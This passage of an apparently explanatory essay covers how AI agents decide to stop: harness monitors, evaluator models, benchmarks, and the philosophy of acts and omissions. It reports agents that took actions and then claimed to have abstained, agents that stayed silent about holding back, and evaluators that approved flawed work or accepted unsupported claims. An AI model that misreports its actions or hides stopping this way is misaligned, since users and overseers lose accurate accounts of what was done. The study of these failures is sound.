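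Making it easier to stop also caused some premature stops. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent asked for help without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs used GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on tasks with recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the drop was not statistically significant under the study's strict threshold.

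A good handover also requires a useful message. A language model graded the requests for help and rated nearly all of them as clear about the obstacle. But it rated 35.7% as incomplete about what the agent had already done or tested, which the next person would need to know to continue.

### Predicting failure before it happens

ImpasseBench uses obstacles that an agent can identify with near certainty, but in most hard tasks the agent can only estimate its chance of success. *BAGEN* (2026) examined a simple rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts that it cannot finish.

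This rule can make two mistakes. A "false abort" ends a run that would have succeeded, and a "false continue" does not end a run that later fails. Across the models tested, the rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest false-abort rate, 6.6%. Claude Opus saved less, 28%, but had a false-abort rate of only 2.2%.

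Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, each run costs $2, and the rule halves the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes. It saves about $50, or roughly $17 for each lost success. That would make sense for a routine search, but not for a repair worth hundreds of dollars.

The savings also show that these models often correctly identified a failing run when prompted, yet would have continued without the rule. As with the probes that detect when a reasoning model's answer has settled, useful information about when to stop was available but had too little effect on when the model stopped.

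### How the harness moves the stopping point

The same model may stop at a different point when the text around it changes. For example, Claude can end its turn early because developers add text after tool results. This happens partly because, according to Anthropic's documentation for tools that run on its servers, a message that contains only tool results continues the model's current turn, while any text after those results closes it. A developer who adds "Here's the result" therefore gives the model an example of a turn that ends after a tool call.

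Software can also add text to help a model stop at the right time. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the tool for requesting help. They added a monitor to the harness to detect certain combinations of failures, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When the monitor found one, it reminded the model to consider what work was still possible and supplied a partly completed request for help. The model remained free to continue.

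On 102 new tasks, the model asked for help in 42.5% of runs with lasting barriers when the monitor was used, up from 16.3% without it. After each request, a script removed the obstacle so the agent could resume its work. The share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate hardly changed (50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it). Stopping at the right moment can therefore help an agent eventually complete more work, provided that someone responds.

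### Letting another model decide when the work is done

For premature stopping, a harness can do the reverse and send the model back to work. Claude Code has a command for this called `/goal`. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how it works. The user states a condition, such as "all tests pass", and Claude starts working. Each time Claude ends its turn, a second model, usually a smaller and faster one, reads the condition and the conversation. It then gives one of three verdicts:

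- If the condition is not yet met, the harness starts another turn and passes the evaluator's reason to Claude as guidance.
- If the condition is met, the harness clears the goal and returns control to the user.
- If the condition can never be met, the harness also clears the goal and records a failure.

With this arrangement, a mistaken stop doesn't have to end the task. In the earlier example, an agent with a 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping at each of 180 steps completed the task only 41% of the time. If an evaluator catches nine out of ten mistaken stops, the chance that one ends the task falls to 0.05% per step, and the completion rate rises to about 91%.

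The calculation assumes that the evaluator's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which may not be true. The evaluator in `/goal` cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on the conversation. It can read test results if the agent runs the tests, but it may also accept the agent's unsupported claim that everything works. Anthropic therefore advises users to state a measurable result and how Claude should prove it.

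An evaluator that is too strict could keep sending the agent back to a hopeless task. The "impossible" verdict guards against this, and users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns". The harness also pauses the loop if Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool. If the server is overloaded or the connection drops, the harness retries up to three times before pausing.

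Claude Code also offers a Stop hook, which runs after every turn and can use a program instead of a model to decide whether the agent may stop. A program can check whether the tests pass without relying on the agent's description of the results, but this approach works only for conditions that a program can check.

Anthropic used a more thorough evaluator in its harness for building whole applications. Before each stage, the coding agent and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the application and clicked through it as a user would. If any part of the result fell below the required standard, the stage failed and the coding agent received a list of faults.

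In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games. Working alone, it delivered an application that looked reasonable, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. Working with a planner and an evaluator, it produced a playable game, though the run cost over 20 times as much. This was a single example, and the planner had also written a much more ambitious specification, so the improvement did not come from the evaluator alone.

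Early versions of the evaluator were too lenient. They found real problems but described them as minor and approved the work. They also missed faults because they tested only the obvious features. Anthropic's engineer improved the evaluator over several rounds by reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement differed from his. According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

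An evaluator's value also depends on the model it checks. When Anthropic moved to Opus 4.6, it replaced the checks after each stage with a single check at the end. The new model could reliably complete more tasks by itself, and on those tasks the evaluator only added overhead. The evaluator still found important faults in the model's work on tasks near the limit of its ability.

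## Whether ending a response is an act or a refraining

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to remove mould from a bathroom wall. The model recommends bleach, explains how to apply it and then produces EOS without warning the user never to mix bleach with ammonia. We can describe the last step as ending the reply, or as writing nothing more and so not giving the warning. If the user later gets hurt, the first description suggests that the harm came from something the model did, and the second that it came from something the model did not do.

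Several facts favour calling the ending an act. The software selects EOS in the same way as any word, and reinforcement learning can make it more or less likely. Selecting it also changes something by returning control to the user. In the chapter "Act and Ability" of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes acts, which make changes happen, from activities, which keep a process going. Running is an activity, but starting and stopping running are acts of a kind, and ceasing to talk can be one too. In this sense, writing a reply resembles an activity and ending it resembles an act.

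The case for calling it a refraining is that the user receives nothing new when the model produces EOS, which stands for no word and never appears on the screen. When a person finishes speaking, it would be odd to count their silence as one more thing they said. After EOS, the user simply gets no more text, including any warning that might have come next.

### Can a model's output be an action?

Either description is correct only if a model can act, and a system can produce an output without acting. A thermostat switches a boiler off, but few people would say that it acts or that it refrains from heating the house.

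In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They draw on theories of mind in which an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and continuing source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. EOS fits their argument fairly well, because developers and training data determine what counts as a good place to stop, and a chat model's turn begins only when somebody sends it a message.

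This is a strong objection to the claim that a model deliberately withholds a warning. It has less force when the question is only about what a policy selects, because a policy can select EOS, and so make a decision in the thin sense, whether or not it has goals of its own. Philosophers' tests for acts and omissions mostly compare what an agent did with what else it could have done, and that comparison is possible for a policy too. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) mentions a wide sense of "action" that covers computer programs and starter motors, but distinguishes it from the agency he studies. An answer in the thin sense can classify the model's contribution to an outcome, but it gives no grounds for blame.

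### What it takes to refrain

Von Wright defines forbearing, or refraining, as not doing something that one can do. If a window is already closed, a person in the room neither closes it nor refrains from closing it, because nobody can close a closed window. Likewise, nobody refrains from changing the weather, because nobody can change it.

He calls this the weakest of several senses. In a stronger one, the agent also knows that it can do the thing. In a still stronger one, it decides not to, and in the strongest, it also feels tempted to do it.

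Even the weakest sense of forbearing requires ability, which for von Wright means normally succeeding when one tries, not succeeding once by luck. This matters for language models because the softmax gives every possible text some probability. A model could write out a stranger's password by chance, but it lacks the ability to do so, and therefore does not forbear when it ends a reply without the password. A chat model that reliably explains the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia when asked does have the ability to give that warning, so it forbears in the weakest sense when it ends a reply without it. In the same sense, it also forbears to write a sonnet and to recite the planets, since it is able to do both.

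The stronger senses would rule out most of these, but applying them requires evidence that the model had the option of giving the warning and did not take it. Research on the internal signals connected with stopping has mostly measured how much text remains, not what the model leaves out.

Belnap analyses refraining as something the agent does. His logic uses the phrase "sees to it that", shortened to "stit". If $\alpha$ is the agent and $Q$ is a state of affairs, such as the reply containing a warning, then refraining from $Q$ is

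$$[\alpha \ \text{stit}: \neg [\alpha \ \text{stit}: Q]]$$

An agent refrains from seeing to it that $Q$ when it sees to it that it does not see to it that $Q$. An agent sees to something only if its earlier choice guaranteed that outcome and the outcome was not already guaranteed regardless of what the agent chose. Selecting EOS meets both conditions in the mould example, provided that the software samples at random. Once the model has selected EOS, its reply cannot contain a warning, but if it had selected another token, it might have written one later. Selecting the ordinary words before EOS was not refraining, because a warning could still have followed each of them.

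The same logic shows how much of a reply depends on its last token. Belnap discusses a runner who completes a mile in exactly ten minutes and could have dropped out at any moment. He assumes that there is no last moment for dropping out, so only the whole chain of choices guarantees the result. A model's choices come one at a time, and there is a last one. Selecting EOS guarantees that the reply is exactly this text, whereas the earlier tokens guarantee only how it begins.

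If refraining is something an agent does, then "the model ended its reply" and "the model refrained from giving a warning" can both describe the same selection of the end-of-sequence token. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* compares Belnap's kind of analysis with von Wright's and notes that the two are provably equivalent in some logical frameworks. Informally, when an agent could have done something but did not, it made sure of not doing it by doing whatever it did instead.

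The two accounts can give different answers for a language model, though, depending on how the software selects tokens. Under greedy selection, only one token can follow a given prefix. Belnap allows for moments when an agent has only one possible choice, as when it is asleep, and then it sees to nothing and refrains from nothing. Ability in von Wright's sense does not depend on the occasion. A model that can usually write safety warnings keeps that ability even where greedy selection is certain to pick EOS, so by his definition it still forbears. To ask in Belnap's terms whether a model refrains under greedy selection, one has to count the other tokens in the vocabulary as alternatives, although the software was never going to choose them.

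Philosophers also disagree about whether refraining is an event or only the absence of one. The 1985 dissertation *Omissions and Other Acts* argues that a theory of agency built on events cannot account for omissions, because many of them do not correspond to any bodily movement. For example, a person who does not vote may do many other things that day, but none of them is the omission.

Randolph Clarke holds that a person can intentionally omit something without intentionally doing something else that they believe rules it out, according to *Omissions*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He also denies that an intentional omission requires a decision or an intention not to do the thing. He holds that omitting and refraining are not simply special cases of action, according to Florida State University's *Randolph Clarke, Omissions*.

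EOS is in one respect an easier case than the person who does not vote, because a natural stop always includes an event that software can record, with a position in the sequence and a probability. But that does not make the event identical to the omission. If Clarke is right, the selection of EOS is distinct from the missing warning and may only help to explain it.

### What would have happened anyway

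Distinguishing doing harm from allowing it is a closely related problem in moral philosophy. Alan Donagan, Jonathan Bennett and Warren Quinn proposed tests for this distinction, but they devised them for people. Applying the tests to EOS therefore extends their work and involves choices they did not have to make.

Donagan's test, from *The Theory of Morality* (1977), depends on what would have happened if the agent had not exercised its agency. As Bennett restates it in *Negation and Abstention*, a person allows an outcome if they could have prevented it and it would have come about even if their agency had lapsed. If it came about only because they exercised their agency, they made it happen. Someone who watches a tree fall allows it to fall, because it would have fallen even if they had been asleep.

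A lapse of agency is fairly easy to imagine in a person, whose body keeps breathing, and perhaps twitches, while they make no choices. The idea resembles von Wright's view that to act is to interfere with the course of nature. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) represents his account as a fork, with one branch for the agent's action and another for leaving nature alone. A language model has no second branch, because the loop takes a token from it at every step and the vocabulary has no option for selecting nothing.

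Emitting EOS can be compared with a halted computation. If the server crashed just before EOS, no more text would appear and the user would get no warning, so by this comparison the model merely allows both outcomes. But a crash would not produce a completed turn, because the software would report an error or wait. The model therefore makes the turn end as complete by emitting EOS.

Another substitute keeps the loop running without the model's guidance, for instance by drawing tokens at random until the output reaches its limit, which would give the user a page of gibberish. Compared with this substitute, the model makes the text end where it does, but it still only allows the warning to be missing, since random tokens would almost certainly not contain one either.

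With a token limit, the output would end eventually even without EOS, so by emitting EOS the model determines only where the output ends and how the software records the ending, not whether it ends. In a basic harness, even the record may make little difference, since the job closes after either kind of ending.

The standard objection to Donagan's test concerns involuntary movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Bennett's example of Henry, who feels the onset of a spasm that would jerk his hand onto a button and set off an alarm. He suppresses the spasm. Since the alarm would have sounded without his effort, Donagan's test implies that Henry made it stay silent, but intuitively he only refrained from setting it off.

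Something similar can happen with EOS. A base model may run on past the end of its reply and write the user's next message. If a chat model would do the same when its agency lapsed, then it prevents that invented message from appearing by selecting EOS. But it seems more natural to say that the model just didn't write one.

### Counting the alternatives

Bennett's own test compares how many of the ways an agent could have behaved would have led to the outcome with how many would not. He illustrates it with a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one case, the agent pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. Almost anything else the agent might have done would have left it standing, so Bennett calls the agent "positively relevant" to the crash, meaning that the agent makes it happen. In the other case, the vehicle is already rolling and the agent does not put a rock in its way. Only a few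 movements would have stopped it, so the agent is "negatively relevant" to the crash, meaning that the agent allows it.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and only EOS returns control to the user. Only one of the model's 100,000 alternatives has that result, so the model is positively relevant to control returning at that moment.

If the model had written "the" instead, the output would have continued, as it would have with any of 99,998 other tokens. So by the same test, the model would only have allowed the output to continue, although it would have made the word "the" appear.

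The answer is different for the missing warning. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 tokens, such as "Never" or "Caution", could begin a warning at this point. The other 99,950 (99.95%), including EOS, could not, so the model is only negatively relevant to the omission.

Bennett also puts the test in terms of explanation, looking for the least informative fact about the agent's conduct that, together with the circumstances, fully explains the outcome. An explanation of why control returned has to mention that the model selected EOS, but the fact that the model did not write a warning is enough to explain why the user got none.

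#### Tokens, continuations or probabilities

Counting single tokens is too simple for the warning, because a model that writes "Also" may still give the warning two sentences later. A better count would cover whole continuations. There are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ ways to continue a reply by 20 tokens. A particular warning of ten tokens could start at any of 11 positions, with the other ten tokens free to vary, so it appears in at most

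$$11 \times 100{,}000^{10} = 1.1 \times 10^{51}$$

of them. That is about one continuation in $10^{49}$. Allowing for a million different wordings raises the share only to about one in $10^{43}$, so the model is still negatively relevant to the omission.

However, nearly all of these continuations are gibberish, and it hardly matters that gibberish lacks a warning. If the count included only sensible continuations, perhaps 60% would contain the warning and 40% would not. Bennett's test would then be inconclusive, because it requires one group to be far larger than the other.

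Another way to measure the alternatives is to weight them by the model's own probabilities. This excludes gibberish almost completely, but it has an odd result. If one model stops at this point 95% of the time, and another stops 2% of the time and otherwise adds the warning, then when both select EOS, the first would merely allow control to return and the warning to be missing, while the second would make both happen. The more strongly training had disposed a model to stop, the less any stop would count as the model's doing. Changing the temperature could also turn a making into an allowing. Bennett considered measures based on probability and on difficulty but could not get either to work.

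He prefers to measure the space by specificity, so two descriptions of how a person moves take up the same amount of it if they are equally specific. This suits tokens better than bodily movements, since each token is an equally specific way to fill the next position. But developers choose the list of tokens. If a developer added ten million spare stop tokens that all worked, about 99% of the vocabulary would end the output. Stopping would then count as an allowing under the test, even if every reply stayed the same.

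One could also group all the ordinary tokens together. The self-terminating models described earlier compute the stopping probability separately, which amounts to choosing first between stopping and continuing. With only two alternatives, neither side is far larger than the other, so the test again gives no answer. Bennett saw a similar difficulty in a story about a man whose accountant is about to give $1,000 of his money to a village by mistake. Telling the accountant not to requires a fairly specific movement, so it counts as positive. But as a use of money, it is one of many ways of not giving the $1,000 to the village. Bennett found no general rule for choosing between such descriptions.

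#### Stillness and stop tokens

The most persistent objection to Bennett's test concerns people who keep still. Quinn discussed two such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In one, Henry is in a room full of dust. If he stays still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent it. In the other, any movement will trigger a motion detector and kill Bill.

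In the first case, only one of Henry's options leads to Bill's death, so Bennett's test implies that Henry makes it happen by keeping still. In the second, almost all of his options lead to it, so Henry merely allows it by waving an arm. Most people would say the opposite in both cases. Their moral judgements agree with this, since it seems permissible for Henry to keep still in the dusty room if that is the only way to save five others, but not to move in front of the detector for the same purpose.

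As in the dusty room, one option, EOS, leads to the outcome and a great many avoid it. If EOS is a kind of stillness, Quinn's objection applies and the model only allows control to return. But the objection seems weaker for EOS than for Henry. Henry can keep still by doing nothing, whereas a model has to compute scores for the whole vocabulary before the software can select EOS, just as it does for a word. EOS does resemble stillness in that no text follows it, but the model is still only afterwards, when the software no longer runs it.

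Bennett replies to the Henry case that keeping still rarely makes a difference in ordinary life, so people assume that the person allowed whatever follows from it. If Henry had to strain to keep still, his stillness would feel more like making something happen. Bennett also describes someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by keeping still, which few people would call merely allowing her to die.

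A second objection comes from Frances Howard-Snyder. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor while another, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan might have done would have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan only allowed the death, though he plainly killed Victor. A token limit can be a similar backup. If a model selects EOS one token before the limit, control would soon have returned no matter which token it selected. The log would still correctly record a natural stop.

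### The most direct contribution

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He classifies cases by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. The agent does the harm if that contribution is an action, and allows it if the contribution is a failure to act. When one contribution matters only because it explains another, the second is more direct.

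The model's most direct contribution to the return of control is selecting EOS, with no failure to act in between. Selecting EOS explains the user's injury, however, only by explaining why the model did not write the warning. The failure to write it is therefore the more direct contribution to the injury, so under Quinn's test the model's part in the injury counts as allowing it.

Quinn adds an exception for objects that act on a person's behalf. A man is on a train heading for someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but does not, because he wants to reach his destination. In Quinn's view, he kills the person on the track, because the train is acting for him. If he had another reason for not stopping it and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would only have let the person die.

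A harness can resemble the train, for example if it automatically publishes an agent's code when the agent ends its turn. If the agent stops in order to get faulty code published, the publication might count as the agent's own action under Quinn's exception. The exception does not apply if the agent stops for another reason. The selection of EOS could be identical in both cases, so the thin sense of decision cannot distinguish them. That would require evidence of what the model was aiming at.

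The main difficulty with Quinn's test is that it takes the difference between action and inaction for granted. Bennett points out that without some limit on what counts as a kind of action, "not pushing the vehicle" could be one. Pushing a vehicle off a cliff would then be a case of allowing, because the crash would occur through the agent's failure to perform that action. Similarly, EOS can be described as the action of stopping or as a failure to continue, and any other token as the action of continuing or as a failure to stop. Treating each selection of a token as an action avoids the problem, but then a model acts at every step, and its inaction can consist only in what its reply leaves out.

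### When the answer depends on the outcome

The table collects these results. It uses token counts for Bennett's test and assumes that no limit is about to take effect.

| Outcome of selecting EOS | Donagan | Bennett | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software receives a completed turn | Made | Made | Made |
| The text ends at this point | Allowed if the alternative is a crash, made if it is random text | Made | Made |
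| The user gets no warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Bennett thought that his test and Donagan's each capture part of the ordinary distinction, and that people feel sure of a case only when both tests give the same answer. If he is right, one can say with some confidence that a model makes its turn end and allows the warning to be missing. It is less certain whether the model makes the text end or only lets it end, because the answer depends on what one imagines in place of the model.

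Whether EOS is an act or a refraining therefore depends on which outcome one names and which part of the system one is describing. Von Wright defines an act by its result. A person who opens a window to cool a room performs two acts with one set of movements, one resulting in an open window and the other in a cooler room. Similarly, a model can end a turn, close a job and omit a warning by selecting one token. The selection counts as ending a turn only if the turn ends. In the chatbot bug of 2023, GPT-4 selected an end-of-text token without ending anything, because the software ignored it.

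Philosophers disagree about how much the classification matters morally. Bennett thought that his distinction has no moral weight of its own, since it can hardly matter how many other movements would have had the same effect. Quinn thought that people have stronger rights against harmful action than against harmful inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her work on self-driving cars and other machines, Frances Kamm separates two kinds of reason for prohibiting harmful action. Reasons based on the status of the victim apply to machines as well as people, while reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. Even if a model is only negatively relevant to a missing warning, the user's injury is just as serious, and the developers who trained the model to stop there made choices of their own.

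When an agent ends its turn with half the tests unwritten, it makes the harness close the job and allows the tests to stay unwritten. These outcomes need different fixes. A developer can change the first without modifying the model, by having the harness check the work before it accepts the ending. The agent or someone else still has to write the missing tests.

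## How the effect of stopping depends on what came before

Suppose a traveller has a seat on a morning flight and tells an agent to cancel it and book a window seat on the next departure. If the agent ends its turn before cancelling anything, the traveller still has the morning seat. If it stops after cancelling but before rebooking, the traveller has no seat. If it stops after rebooking, the traveller has the seat they asked for.

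The model emits the same EOS token at all three points, and the harness records the same stop reason. By the tests of Donagan, Bennett and Quinn, the model makes its turn end each time. The results differ because of what the agent had already done.

The order of the steps also matters. If an agent books the new seat before cancelling the old one and stops between the two steps, the traveller has two seats, which may cost money but doesn't leave them stranded.

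### Cancelling first and checking later

Agents sometimes stop at the worst point. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. In another case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Their benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ only in one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. The agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other by refusing or asking for clarification. Stopping silently partway through does not count as abstaining. An agent gets a pair right only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and random choices score at most 25%.

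Of the 17 models tested, all available by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

In 19.7% of the runs that called for abstaining, the agent went ahead. In 17.8% it took no harmful step but failed to say that it was holding back. If an agent did this with the flight, the traveller would keep the morning seat but might believe the change had gone through. In 2.6% of runs the agent took the step and then claimed to have abstained.

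The agents often had the information they needed. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, a tool result had revealed it before the agent went ahead. Models were no better at abstaining when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only required information (61.8%). The difference between these two kinds of task is crucial for the traveller, because stopping does little harm only if the agent stops before cancelling.

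*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) gives an example of an agent that stopped in time. A user asks a DeepSeek agent to cancel a ticket from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, but only if it is refundable. The basic agent wrongly treats the booking as less than 24 hours old and cancels it. With the paper's authorisation system added, the agent finds that the ticket does not qualify, leaves the booking in place and offers to refer the request to a person.

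### Advice that ends before its warning

A text-only reply can also be dangerous if it stops partway. In the earlier mould example, the model explains how to use bleach and stops before the warning about ammonia. If it had stopped before mentioning bleach, the user would have had less advice but also less need for the warning.

Unlike the cancelled ticket, the advice does no harm until the user follows it, so a later message could still supply the warning if the user knows that something is missing. The user can see that a reply is incomplete when a token limit cuts it off mid-sentence, but a reply looks finished when the model emits EOS after a complete sentence. A natural stop can therefore be more dangerous than a cutoff at almost the same place.

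If a model gives the warning before the instructions, it can stop at any point after the warning without leaving the user with only the instructions. Similarly, if it makes a new booking before cancelling the old one, stopping between the two steps doesn't leave the user without a booking.

### Starting a harmful sequence and failing to halt it

Philippa Foot's account of doing and allowing harm suits these cases because it covers a whole sequence of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes four relations an agent can have to a sequence that ends in harm. The examples in the table apply these relations to software agents.

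| Relation | Meaning | Example | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Setting the sequence going | An agent sends a payment to the wrong account | Doing |
| Sustaining | Keeping it going when it would have stopped | An agent keeps restarting a faulty program that deletes files | Doing |
| Enabling | Removing something that would have stopped it | An agent switches off a filter that was blocking an attack | Allowing |
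| Forbearing to prevent | Not stopping it when one could | An agent sees that the airline has cancelled a flight and ends its turn without telling the traveller | Allowing |

If the agent stops before cancelling the morning flight, there is normally no harmful sequence to prevent. If it stops after rebooking, it has already halted the sequence. If it stops after cancelling but before rebooking, it forbears to prevent the harm, which Foot counts as allowing it. But the agent also cancelled the flight, which led to the harm, so it contributed to the outcome by more than ending its turn.

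Foot holds that a person can do something by failing to act. She says an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. An AI agent that promises to rebook a flight and then ends its turn without doing so may be in a similar position, because the traveller has made plans that depend on the rebooking.

The cancellation itself is harder to classify. It may start the sequence that leaves the traveller stranded. Or one could say that the traveller was always going to be stuck without a ticket, so the agent only removed what protected them. Foot would call that enabling, and therefore allowing. But it seems wrong to say that an agent that cancels someone's ticket by mistake merely allows them to lose their seat.

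### Taking away a protection

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in cases where someone removes a barrier to harm. In one case, a person jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a self-standing net below, and the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. In another, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator disconnects the patient to save five others, and seems only to let the patient die.

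Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) separates such cases by whether the person who withdraws the protection also provided it, whether it sustains itself or needs more from that person, and whether it is already working. In his view, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person provided it and it either needs more from them or is not yet working. McMahan considers only life-supporting aid and protection, so applying these criteria to a plane ticket extends his account.

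The traveller provided the original ticket by buying it. The agent's cancelling it therefore counts as doing, whatever the answers to the other two questions. Suppose the agent then puts a temporary hold on a new seat and ends its turn before confirming the seat. The agent provided the hold, and the hold still needs one more step from the agent, so letting it expire counts as allowing.

A confirmed new seat is a less clear case. The booking lasts without further work, so if the agent later cancels it by mistake, whether this counts as doing or allowing depends on whether the ticket is already working before the flight leaves. If the ticket is like a net waiting to catch someone, it is not yet working, and the agent merely allows the loss. But the agent booked the seat for the traveller with the traveller's money, so one could also say that the traveller provided it, in which case cancelling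 it would count as doing.

The traveller also asked for the original cancellation, which suggests that the agent was withdrawing the protection on its owner's behalf. That is a good defence if the agent goes on to rebook. It is weaker if no replacement exists, because the traveller asked to exchange one seat for another and did not agree to end up without a seat.

McMahan's rivals classify the removal of barriers differently:

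- **Always doing.** Quinn and Bennett hold this view, although it makes the doctor's choice look like a killing.
- **Always allowing.** Samuel Rickless argues that the enemy in the net case seems worse only because of his malice.
- **Depends on ownership.** Fiona Woollard counts the removal as part of the harmful sequence, and so as doing, if the barrier belongs to the victim.
- **A third category.** Matthew Hanser calls it preventing someone from being saved, which is morally like allowing harm unless the resource does not belong to the agent. For Timothy Hall, much depends on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing and allowing in how much cost people should bear to avoid it.

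These accounts disagree less about the ticket than about the respirator. Because the seat belongs to the traveller, cancelling it counts as doing harm rather than allowing it on Woollard's account, and Hanser's and Hall's accounts give reasons to treat it as worse than failing to help. Only the view that removal is always allowing implies that cancelling the seat is no worse than declining to book it.

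### Letting one's own earlier act do harm

At the halfway point, the agent has already cancelled the ticket and must choose whether to put things right. Philosophers call failing to do so "letting oneself do harm". In the standard example, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to become a killing, though her silence is not itself a killing.

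Her silence seems worse than merely allowing harm. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* describes a variant in which she can either warn her victim or save two strangers from drowning. People normally think one should save the greater number, but here it seems she ought to warn the victim, because she created the threat. Still, her silence seems less bad than doing harm. In Hanna's variant, she can deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain road. That seems wrong even if five people are about to drink the tea. If keeping silent were equivalent to killing five people, killing one to avoid it should be easier to justify.

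Persson finds it hard to justify this middle position. It gives special importance to what a person does now, and he asks why the present moment should matter so much. It also gives special importance to harm from one's own actions, which he thinks can look self-indulgent, since the victims of other people's actions suffer just as much. He first presented the problem as a paradox, in which the silence is both permissible as an allowing and impermissible as a doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reply that most defenders of the distinction contrast doing harm with *merely* allowing it, and the poisoner does more than merely allow a death.

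Frances Kamm's account of letting die suggests why an agent that caused a problem is in a different moral position from a bystander. She argues that when someone merely lets a person die, the victim loses only what they would have had with that agent's help. If the booking agent stops before cancelling, the traveller loses only the better seat it would have provided, but if it stops after cancelling, they lose a seat they already had without its help. A second agent that finds the booking missing and does nothing hasn't taken anything from the traveller.

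This gives developers a reason to train agents to do more before stopping once they have changed something, whether or not the model is to blame. After cancelling a flight, an agent should at least look for other flights, try to restore the old booking and tell the traveller if both fail. But the mountain road example suggests that the agent should not break into another passenger's booking to repair its own mistake. Similarly, the stuck agents in ImpasseBench should not have tried workarounds they had no permission to use.

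The same reasoning applies to the mould reply. A model has a stronger reason to add the warning if it has recommended bleach than if it has only answered a question about the colour of the tiles, because without the warning its own advice may cause the injury.

### What inaction baselines charge for stopping

Researchers in reinforcement learning face a mathematical version of this problem when they try to prevent side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase on its way across a room. A common method penalises the agent for changing the world from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as

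$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

To find the baseline state, designers need a null action, or "noop". Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The *initial* inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken the noop at every step since the start. The *stepwise* inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had replaced only its last action with the noop.

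For the flight, let $d$ be 1 if the traveller has no seat but would have one in the baseline, and 0 otherwise. If stopping counts as the noop, the two baselines give these charges before multiplying by $\beta$:

| What the agent does | Initial baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before cancelling | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels | 1 | 1 |
| Stops after cancelling | 1 | 0 |
| Rebooks after cancelling | 0 | 0 |

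The initial baseline still compares the traveller's situation with the morning seat, so it penalizes the agent for leaving them without one. In the stepwise baseline the seat is already gone, so stopping adds no penalty. Stopping is never penalized under that baseline, because it is exactly what the baseline prescribes. If $d$ counted improvements as well as losses, as some measures do, the stepwise baseline would even give a penalty of 1 for rebooking and 0 for stopping.

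The initial baseline can also favour giving up if it applies the same penalty at every step. Suppose the agent needs five more tool calls to rebook, and the traveller has no seat until the fifth. The penalties add up to 5 for rebooking but only 2 for cancelling and stopping immediately, because ending the task avoids later penalties.

A later method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives the final state more weight. It rewards the agent for leaving future tasks possible, with a weight of 1 on the state in which the task ends and $1 - \gamma$ on every earlier state, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the same weights apply to the flight penalties, the penalty is 0.05 for rebooking and 1.01 for stopping after the cancellation, so the agent has a reason to finish.

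#### Delayed effects and offsetting

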